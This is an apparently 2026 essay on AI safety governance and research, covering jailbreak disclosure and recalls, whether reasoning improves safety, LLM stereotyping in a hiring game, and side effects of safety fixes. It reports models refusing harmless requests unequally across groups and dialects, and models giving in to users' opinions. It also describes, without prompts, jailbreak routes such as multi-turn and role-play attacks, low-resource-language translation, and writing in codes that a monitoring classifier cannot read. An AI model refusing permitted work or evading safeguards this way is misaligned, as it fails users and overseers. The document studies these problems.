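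Secrecy protects people only until someone else finds the same technique. Suppose that the chance of an attacker discovering it independently is 1% a day. After n days without a fix, the chance that at least one has done so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance is about 5% if the developer fixes the weakness within five days, and about 60% if the fix takes 90 days. A publication deadline gives the developer a reason to hurry, while a permanent ban on talking about a jailbreak does nothing to shorten the delay.

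Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a compromise. Researchers would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but could describe the weakness in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay, and could tell governments and other affected developers at any time. An independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them and notify everyone affected. The CERT Coordination Center, at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has done this for software since 1988. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process, though developers don't have to respond.

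Developers in the Frontier Model Forum already have a private channel for exchanging information, and the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the things they can share. The channel can spread a fix quickly among member companies, but an outside researcher cannot use it to check whether anyone acted on a report.

### Recall, staged release or a minimum standard

A government that learns of a serious jailbreak can order the developer to withdraw the model. For each day until a fix is ready,

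net benefit of a recall = h − c

where h is the expected harm that the recall prevents and c is the value that users lose. If a jailbreak added a chance of one in 100,000 per day of an epidemic costing $1 trillion, h would be $10 million a day, which could justify withdrawing even a very useful model. If weaker models offer the same help, h is close to zero and the recall costs more than it prevents.

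Officials rarely know h when a report arrives, so a brief suspension can be reasonable while experts check. But the check need not take weeks. Anthropic had confirmed by the evening of 12 June that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws. The order was also poorly designed for its purpose. It depended on users' nationality, which has little to do with whether they are criminals, and it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders the government wanted to help. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. That is probably right, since the UK AI Security Institute had found even universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by December 2025.

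Staged release avoids some of this disruption, because fewer people depend on the model when testers find a problem. On 26 June, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners first, at the government's request, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default and asked for a repeatable one. A preview helps only if the developer uses the time well, and the UK institute was still finding universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 up to the full launch.

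Lawmakers could instead require tests before any release. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models, with legal standards for safety and robustness. Anthropic also wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. For now, it has promised to give the US government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to report significant jailbreaks.

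A legal process would have given Anthropic reasons for the June order and a way to contest them. It might not have prevented the bypass, since the government had helped test Fable 5 before the launch. Testing before release therefore has to be combined with reporting afterwards. The law would also need a standard that models can meet. Requiring no jailbreaks at all would keep every model off the market. A limit on how severe a jailbreak can be, or a minimum number of hours that specialists must need to find one, would separate strong safeguards from weak ones.

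All these measures can fail if they apply to only one model at a time. An attacker who can't jailbreak Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5, which was far cheaper to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore proposes a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards", consisting only of defences that at least some leading developers already use. Companies would find it hard to argue that such a standard is technically impossible, although smaller developers might find it expensive.

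The United States has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a comment for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the autumn agreement between the White House and leading AI companies as a path to self-regulation. But Londono says it leaves questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Self-regulation can adapt faster than a statute when attackers change their methods. However, the companies with the weakest safeguards would have to do the most work to meet a common standard, so they have the strongest reason not to join a voluntary one.

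## Does better reasoning remove these risks?

Companies would need fewer classifiers, audits and common standards if smarter models became safer by themselves. If bias, misuse and jailbreaks came from weak reasoning, safety scores should rise along with scores in mathematics and science. Safety scores should have little to do with capability if the three risks are separate from reasoning limits, and a risk could even grow as models improve.

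Researchers can test this by comparing many models, but more capable models usually differ from weaker ones in their safety training too. Comparing the same model with reasoning switched on and off largely avoids that problem.

### Comparing safety scores with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made a broad comparison of models from that time. Their title is a word for presenting a general gain in capability as progress in safety. They first combined 12 tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning into one score for each of 26 chat models:

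capability of model i = Σⱼ wⱼ zᵢⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the model's result on test j, rescaled so that every test has the same average and spread. The weights wⱼ make the scores differ as much as possible between models. This one score captured about 71% of the variation in the results, because models that do well on one test usually do well on the others.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety test, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. If no models tie, it is

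ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1. In these results, a higher score always means a safer model:

| What the test rewards | Correlation with capability |
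|---|---|
| Knowing everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Answering BBQ's bias questions when the text contains the answer | 0.77 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| Not favouring stereotyped sentences | 0.29 |
| Avoiding stereotyped answers on BBQ when the text does not contain the answer | −0.37 |
| Resisting three kinds of jailbreak | −0.28 to −0.43 |
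| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of about 0.82. Ren and colleagues call anything below 0.40 low. With only 26 models, a correlation weaker than about 0.39 in either direction could plausibly be due to chance, so most of the correlations for bias and jailbreaks are compatible with no relationship.

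The two BBQ results show why the choice of test matters. More capable models do better when the text contains the answer, because the task then mainly requires reading well. But the more capable models of 2024 were no better at avoiding guesses based on stereotypes when the text didn't contain the answer. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting the easier half of BBQ as a measure of safety.

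They also suggest that a model's knowledge and its behaviour may be different things. More capable models had more knowledge of ethics but were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. The weapons figures also measure knowledge, so they show what someone with harmful aims could get from a model without safeguards rather than how often people misuse it.

### Does capability protect against jailbreaks?

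The UK AI Security Institute made a similar comparison with attacks written by people, taken from a 2025 competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the competition, in which participants tried to make AI agents break their rules by writing to them directly or by hiding instructions in material the agents read. The institute plotted each model's resistance against its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found an R² of 0.097.

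R² measures how well a straight line through the points predicts resistance from capability:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a model's actual resistance, ŷᵢ is the line's prediction, and ȳ is the average for all models. An R² of 1 means every point lies on the line, and 0 means the line predicts no better than the average. The R² here is 0.097, so capability accounts for about a tenth of the variation in resistance. Predicting resistance from the line would give errors only about 5% smaller than guessing the average every time.

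The line did slope upwards, as Davies points out, so more capable models tended to be slightly harder to attack. The correlation (the square root of R²) is about 0.31. If the plot covered the 19 models in the benchmark that grew out of the competition, a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in five.

A comparison limited to leading models can also hide a relationship between capability and resistance to attack, because the models' capabilities differ so little. However, the 2024 comparison included much weaker models and didn't find one either. Individual cases are consistent with this. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. In addition, o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different resistance.

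Newer results from the security vendor Cisco include some cases in which a larger model was easier to attack than smaller ones. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with multi-turn attacks, which succeeded 24.7% of the time against GPT-5.4 but 12.2% and 12.6% of the time against its smaller versions, Mini and Nano. By July 2026, when FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the cost of jailbreaking a leading model varied enormously from company to company.

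A more capable model can even be easier to attack if its safeguards stay the same. The UK institute gives the example of an attacker who writes in a language or code that the model can interpret but the classifier monitoring it can't.

### What happens when a model reasons before answering

Reasoning gives a model more opportunity to notice a trick. But it can also help the model find a reason to comply, or produce a more useful answer if it complies.

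In early tests, DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was safer than its counterpart without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, on one measure and less safe on another. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at Cisco, compared the two models in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*. R1 responded safely to 51.6% of requests in a broad test based on company policies and government rules, against 38.8% for V3. On a test of harmful programming tasks, R1 responded safely only 49.6% of the time, against 82.2% for V3.

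When R1 did help, it helped more than V3. In simulated conversations where the models tried to deceive a victim, another model rated R1's skill at 2.89 out of 5 and V3's at 2.17. OpenAI's o3-mini is also a reasoning model, but it almost always declined to start such an attack. Differences in safety training probably explain much of the gap between o3-mini and R1.

Other researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) did this with three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 2,000 harmful requests from a collection of jailbreaks. Conley and Chang did it with Grok 4.1 Fast:

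| Model | Attack | Harmful results without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Jailbreak collection | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | Jailbreak collection | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | Jailbreak collection | 30.9% | 41.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Single prompts | 34.2% | 24.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Several turns | 88.3% | 43.5% |

The drop for Grok is far too large to be due to chance, since each version faced hundreds of multi-turn attacks. But a test made up only of attacks can't show whether a model got better at spotting harm or started refusing more requests of every kind.

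*SafeRBench* (2025) also tested Qwen3 and found that reasoning made the medium-sized models safer but the smallest and largest less safe. This partly contradicts the Qwen3 rows in the table, so the effect probably depends on the requests and on how researchers grade the answers. *The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that models were easier to jailbreak with reasoning on, and that inserting safety instructions into the reasoning greatly reduced harmful answers. In the Gray Swan competition, reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more resistant, while longer reasoning made almost no difference to o3-mini.

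In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) offer the best explanation so far for these conflicting results. They gave four open-weight models about 2,500 harmful requests and 2,900 harmless ones, and sampled 32 answers to each with reasoning and 32 without. Reasoning left the majority decision to answer or refuse unchanged for 70% to 97% of requests. Where the decision changed, no model improved on both kinds of request, because three models complied more with both and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused more of both. OpenAI trains its models to reason about safety rules, which may be why gpt-oss-20b refused more.

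The decision also seems to come very early. Ri and colleagues trained a simple probe on the model's activations at the first token of its reasoning. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the probe ranked the pair correctly 84% to 95% of the time. This alone doesn't make the reasoning useless, because many requests are easy to judge at once. They therefore cut the reasoning off after the first fifth, had the model complete its answer eight times, and measured how much the outcomes varied:

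variation = 4q(1 − q)

Here q is the share of completions that refuse. The result is 1 if half of them refuse and 0 if all agree. It was below 0.2 in every model, and 0.2 is about the value when 19 out of 20 completions make the same choice.

Between 15% and 34% of the models' reasoning texts swung at least once between favouring refusal and favouring an answer, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no measurable effect on the outcome. The rest usually moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested, so written reasoning can affect a safety decision, though it rarely did in these models. All four models were of moderate size, and larger closed models may use their reasoning better. FAR.AI found that higher reasoning settings generally make leading models harder to jailbreak, which is some evidence that they do.

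### Stereotypes about groups that don't exist

Wu and colleagues, at Princeton and the University of Chicago, tested whether a model can be prejudiced about groups that nobody has written about, which would be impossible if bias came only from skewed text. They used a hiring game that psychologists had already run with people. The player advises the mayor of an invented town whose residents belong to four groups, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds, one person from each group applies for a job. The player picks one, learns at once whether the hire succeeded, and earns a point if it did.

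The 20 jobs fall into four types, according to whether people associate them with warmth, competence, both or neither. For example, people see doctors as both warm and competent, lawyers as competent but not warm, childcare aides as warm but not competent, and janitors as neither. The player isn't told that every applicant has the same 90% chance of succeeding at every job.

The researchers measured how strongly players sorted the groups into different types of job. If p is the share of a group's hires that went to each type, then

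stratification = 2 − average over the groups of (−Σ p log₂ p)

A score of 0 means that every group's hires are spread evenly over the four types, and 2 means that each group works in only one. Even random choices score about 0.25, because 40 hires rarely divide evenly. The last column of this table translates each score into the share of a group's hires that would have to fall in one type, with the rest spread evenly, to produce it:

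| Who chose | Stratification | Equivalent share in one type of job |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 | 53% |
| People | 0.84 | 76% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, with written reasoning | 0.89 | 78% |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 | 90% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 | 97% |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 | 98% |

Within each family, newer and larger models sorted the groups more strongly. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older, smaller Claude 3 Haiku. *AI Tends to Develop New Stereotypes to Base Hiring Decisions On* (Yildirim, 2026), a news report on the published study, notes that o3 was the most extreme of 15 models.

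The pairing of groups with jobs changed between runs about as much for models as it had for people. If the invented names had triggered associations from the models' training data, the same group should have ended up in the same jobs every time. Claude Sonnet 4 was a partial exception, since its assignments varied much less when it answered directly. The names or their order may have influenced it.

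### Why early luck hardens into a rule

In a game like this, a player has to choose between exploring, which means trying other groups to learn about them, and exploiting, which means repeating what has worked. Suppose a model picks a Tufa as its first doctor and keeps choosing Tufas for that type of job until one fails. With about ten openings of each type, the chance that it never has a reason to try anyone else is

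0.9⁹ = 39%

The model has learned correctly that Tufas make good doctors, but it has no evidence that they are better than the other groups. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* describes the same process in people. One rewarding encounter, which may be pure chance, can discourage someone from looking at alternatives that are just as good.

Wu and colleagues suggest that more capable models do this more because they draw more precise inferences from past results, while a weaker model might choose more randomly. If only 10% of attempts succeed, a player soon fails and tries other groups, and the models did sort less in that version. With written reasoning, Llama 4 Maverick's score fell to 0.31. But with more realistic success rates, from 6% to 87% depending on the job, GPT-4o still scored 0.82 without written reasoning and 0.60 with it.

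Better reasoning might not stop this sorting, even though one could call it a reasoning error. A careful thinker would notice how little the early results prove. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) supports that view. It found that models in simple choice tasks turned small accidental differences into fixed preferences and explored too little when information was most valuable. But in the hiring game, any way of choosing earns 36 points on average, so a model that aims only to maximize points has no reason to stop sorting. A better reasoner would know that it lacked evidence about the Weki, but it might still never hire one as a doctor.

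The attempts to fix the problem fit this explanation. Asking the models to reason in writing usually reduced the sorting a little, but often not by a statistically significant amount. Making their choices more random hardly helped either. Asking them to be fair, or telling them that the town valued diversity, worked only in part. The most effective change was to pay them for variety, with a bonus on each hire of

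1 / (1 + earlier hires from that group in that type of job)

The bonus is a quarter of a point for a fourth Tufa doctor after three others, but a full point for the first Weki doctor. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini sorted less than random assignment would. Real employers couldn't simply copy the method, because rewarding a choice for an applicant's race or sex raises legal problems. And if groups did have different success rates, for instance because of unequal schooling, the bonus could lower the number of good hires.

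The study shows that removing skewed text from a corpus can't prevent every bias, since these models formed new ones from fair feedback. Testing each question separately would also miss these biases, because they develop over a series of decisions. But the game exaggerates what an employer would see. Its applicants differed only by group label, and real employers wait months to learn whether a hire was good. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

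### Where reasoning does reduce bias

Wu and colleagues also had models assign refugees to Canadian cities, a task that gave them more to reason about. When the models knew each person's age and education, the stratification score fell by 0.70 on average. Knowing hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42, although none of these details affected success. Almost every model made fairer assignments when it wrote out its reasoning, whichever details it had. The details may have let the models attribute good results to something other than ethnicity, and reasoning helped them do so. Gemini and Claude still scored around 0.6.

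Reasoning can also counteract associations a model learned in pretraining. It did so in Apsel and Jones's word tests and with Karvonen and Marks's hiring prompts, though not for every model or every prompt.

### Does understanding intent help?

Ren and colleagues list several arguments that greater capability will solve these problems. For example, a model that understands racism better should be easier to instruct not to be racist, and a truly intelligent model shouldn't fall for simple tricks. They call such arguments dubious without measurements, but some have partly held up. In their data, more capable models were more resistant to misleading wording, with a correlation of 0.82 on one test and 0.66 on another that included typos and paraphrases. Such tricks work when a model misreads the text, which more capable models do less often.

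Jailbreaks usually exploit a gap between recognising harm and refusing to help. In role-play, for example, a model can recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it, much as Claude did on the dating apps full of invented people. Better understanding would not have prevented these failures, so developers also have to train a model to act on what it recognises. This is consistent with Davies's conclusion that targeted investment, more than intelligence, has made some models harder to jailbreak.

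In the test of deceptive conversations, o3-mini occasionally began an attack, then recognised the danger and stopped. This is a clear example of how understanding can limit misuse, in a model that its developer had trained to refuse.

A safeguard failure is also more dangerous in a more capable model, because the model can give more help to someone misusing it. The UK institute found that the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in late 2023 and about half of them two years later. A more capable model can better recognise harmful intent when users reveal it, but it will also give better help to users who hide their intent.

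## Does reducing one of the risks make another worse?

Bias, misuse and jailbreaks have different causes, but several of the remedies change the same model parameters. Training a model to treat groups alike can change how readily it refuses harmful requests. A safeguard against misuse can block one group's harmless requests more often than another's.

### Side effects of fixing one risk

Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for side effects in 32 open-weight models that someone had modified to reduce a single risk. They modified 18 themselves by applying six methods to three small models. Two methods targeted harmful answers, two targeted bias and two targeted leaks of private data. The inventors of similar methods had released the other 14 models. The researchers tested each model before and after the change, five times each, and calculated

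relative change = (risk after − risk before) / risk before

One method for making a model forget private data also made Llama-3.2-1B less likely to refuse requests for help with illegal acts. The share it failed to refuse rose from 37.1% to 50.2%.

The results include 166 comparisons on risks that the method was not meant to affect, excluding those where the risk was very low and barely moved. The risk rose significantly in 83, fell significantly in 45 and showed no clear change in 38. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results, but some of the significant changes were tiny. The five runs differed only in how the model sampled its answers, so applying the method again might have different side effects.

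These significant changes give an idea of the range:

| Method and its purpose | Model | Other risk | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Vector, against bias | Gemma-2-2B | Failing to refuse illegal requests | +56% |
| Task Vector, against bias | Llama-3.2-1B | Failing to refuse illegal requests | −3% |
| DAMA, against bias | Llama-2-13B | Failing to refuse illegal requests | +62% |
| Safe Unlearning, against harmful answers | Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with stereotypes | −60% |
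| Safe Unlearning, against harmful answers | Mistral v0.2 | Agreeing with stereotypes | +156% |

After Meng and colleagues trained six models for fairness, three complied with more illegal requests than before and three with fewer. Their methods against harmful answers reduced bias more often than they increased it. Two models were edited with DAMA, which changes the parts of a model that promote stereotypes. Both complied with more harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones, so the edit had not simply made them more permissive.

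One likely cause is that some neurons, the small computing units inside a model, influence two risks in opposite directions. When the researchers kept 83 such neurons fixed while training Llama-3.2-1B to forget private data, the share of illegal requests it failed to refuse rose to 41.9% instead of 50.2%. This supports the explanation, but these neurons account for only part of the effect.

All of these models have 1 to 13 billion parameters and are small and old by the standards of late 2026. The experiments also left out classifiers, so the results may not carry over to commercial products.

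Developers can sometimes make a model safer against harmful requests without making it refuse more harmless ones. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 older open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it complied with harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B refused less than 1% of harmless requests and complied with less than 1% of harmful ones. Airavata, a model built for India, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones.

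### Safeguards that treat people differently

Researchers noticed biased moderation before chatbots became common, as Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) recount in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues showed that classifiers trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. The people who labelled the examples were partly responsible, since they marked fewer tweets as offensive when told the writer's likely dialect. In 2021 other researchers found that a widely used scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' accounts as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts because it scored friendly mock insults as hostile.

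Newer safeguards have similar faults. *Not Safe for All* (2026) tested image generators' filters with prompts in five English dialects, including Jamaican and Singaporean English. One filter blocked too many harmless prompts in dialect, while OpenAI's moderation service missed too many toxic ones. The image generators handled the dialects similarly, so the fault lay mainly in the text filters.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) connects biased moderation to the filtering of training data. It compares three safety classifiers with a blocklist of sexual words, the kind of list that removed so much African American English from C4. The classifiers' agreement with the list was between 0.25 and 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some agreement is reasonable, because both should catch explicit text. But to the extent that the classifiers make the same mistakes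 as the list, the same harmless writing can be removed from the training data and then blocked when someone sends it to the finished model.

Words for groups can also make the model itself refuse a prompt. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the harmless prompts in one test, but 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, refused to respond to a user who had written about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply could be discriminatory. But models can protect some groups too little. Airavata's answers about people with mental disabilities were harmful 9% of the time, its highest rate for any group.

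False refusals can also obstruct work against hate speech. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked nine models to rewrite hateful text without the hate. On the dataset with the most group names, one model refused 32.5% of the time.

Models may also refuse more or less depending on who the user seems to be. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, gave models short biographies of invented users, followed by questions from national election surveys. In three models, the refusal rate varied widely with the user's stated politics:

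| Model | Conservative user | Neutral user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.6% | 33.3% | 21.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 13.5% | 7.0% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.5% | 11.9% | 16.2% |

Any good reason a model may have for not rating a political statement applies equally to conservatives and liberals. GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite refused less often, and their refusal rates varied by no more than five percentage points with any user trait. But Gemini often wrote an overview of the issue without giving the requested rating, which the refusal counts missed. Even after repeated attempts, it gave no usable rating in 47% of cases with conservative users and 37% with liberal ones.

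In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Gemma-3-12B refused more often when a profile named the user's race, and much less often when only the user's dialect suggested it. The comparison used 706 harmless prompts that the model had sometimes refused, so it exaggerates the usual difference. Refusing fewer harmless prompts helps users, but if the model were also more lenient with harmful requests written in dialect, attackers could use dialect as a jailbreak.

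### One gap in the data, two problems

Safety training works less well in languages that it barely covers, which is an example of mismatched generalisation. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text. GPT-4's safeguards failed on 79% of the translated requests, compared with under 1% of the English ones. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a figure below 15% for widely used languages. In 2024 Deng and colleagues found that models were about three times as likely to give harmful answers in languages with little training text as in widely used ones, even when users were not trying to bypass the safeguards.

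The shortage of training text in languages such as Swahili is both a fairness problem and a security problem. A Swahili speaker who asks an ordinary question gets less protection than an English speaker, and an English-speaking attacker can exploit the same weakness with a translation program.

The average gap is now much smaller. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated Deng and colleagues' test in *ROK-FORTRESS*, with 13 newer models and 81,900 answers. In Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, 24.5% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 22.2% in English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese. That difference could be due to chance, but the gap varied widely between models. It was slightly below zero for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, 2.8 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro, 8.8 for Mistral Large 3 and 17.4 for Llama 3.1-8B.

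*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) also found a gap in Llama 3.1-8B, which gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English but 35 to the same prompts in five other languages (9.3% of 375). An automated classifier judged the answers without a human check, so some of the 35 may be misclassified.

A model can also look safe in a language because it understands that language poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. GPT-4o Mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. Aya 101's rate was 35 percentage points lower in Yoruba than in English, but only because it seldom understood the prompts. Improving its Yoruba without extending its safety training could therefore raise its rate of harmful answers.

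Lee and colleagues found a related effect in Korean. Across 14 models, harmfulness scores for jailbreak prompts were about 10 points lower in Korean than in English. When the researchers made the requests without the jailbreak wording, closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but open-weight models were less safe. Part of the apparent safety in Korean probably came from jailbreaks working less well after translation.

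Classifiers have a language gap too. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems in 11 languages on hateful statements that contained no slurs or swearing, and on harmless statements that resembled hate speech, such as replies quoting an insult in order to condemn it. These are some of the results for two recent classifiers, Qwen3Guard-8B and PolyGuard:

| Language | Qwen3Guard: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
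|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| German | 31% | 16% | 65% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Sabadin and colleagues emphasise that PolyGuard both misses hate and flags harmless statements unusually often in Arabic. Their statistics support only the first claim. The differences between languages in hate missed were far larger than chance would produce, but the differences in harmless statements flagged were not.

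A larger classifier did not close the gap. In nine of the languages, the smallest version of Qwen3Guard ranked a hateful statement above a harmless one 65% of the time on average, and the 8B version did so 81% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In Arabic the figure rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi it stayed at 54%. Native speakers could tell the statements apart well in both languages, so the task was possible. However, these classifiers were designed to check requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since all three are connected with a company that develops a different kind of detection system, which they did not test.

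More safety training in neglected languages would address both problems. A quicker, partial remedy is possible because models often detect harm in these languages but don't refuse. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* describes a way to use the harm signal from well-covered languages to trigger refusals in others, without retraining the model.

### When ordinary training weakens refusals

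Companies often train a model further for their own work, which can affect both its safety and its fairness. *Efficiency vs. Alignment* (2025) compared several ways to do this that need little computing power, using harmless data. Methods that add small trainable parts to the model's layers mostly preserved safety and fairness, while methods that train only an addition to the prompt often reduced both. Training on programming tasks also tended to reduce both.

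Meng and colleagues also trained their three small models on school mathematics problems, for comparison with the privacy and fairness methods. After this training, Gemma-2-2B failed to refuse 20% more illegal requests than before, while Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse 6% fewer. The fairness method had raised Gemma's figure by 56%, so ordinary training could explain only part of that increase.

Even training a model to make fewer factual errors can weaken its refusals, which makes misuse easier. *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment* (2025) traces this to attention heads that carry information about both invented facts and refusal, so training that suppresses invented facts also suppresses part of the refusal signal.

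A jailbreak might also bring out prejudice that safety training had only hidden, but there is less evidence for this, and much of it is indirect. After the change to Mistral v0.2, leading questions about groups showed no difference in the model's behaviour, but its agreement with stereotyped statements more than doubled. Different questions, like indirect word tests, can therefore reveal bias that refusals conceal, but this experiment did not use a jailbreak.

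### Testing a change on all three risks

Anyone who changes a model should compare the old and new versions on bias, misuse and jailbreaks, whatever the purpose of the change. For example, an employer that trains its screening assistant to score men and women alike should repeat the matched-pair audit, then check that the assistant still refuses to guess who is pregnant, including when a recruiter presents the request as fiction. The employer should also check whether the assistant now refuses harmless questions about some groups of applicants more often than about others.

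An overall rate of over-refusal can't reveal that last problem, so developers should report the rate for each group, dialect and language, and use enough test cases for each. Sabadin and colleagues calculated that if ten groups all had a true error rate of 10% and 100 test cases each, the highest and lowest measured error rates would still differ by about 9 points on average. Detecting one group with a true rate of 20% takes about 200 cases per group, and detecting one with 15% takes about 800.

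The report should include both the harmful requests that the system let through and the harmless ones it blocked. One system that Sabadin and colleagues tested was a simple list of offensive words. It flagged none of the harmless statements in Hindi, the best result for any language. But it also missed all the hateful ones, because the list contained Hindi words only in their traditional script and the test used Latin letters.
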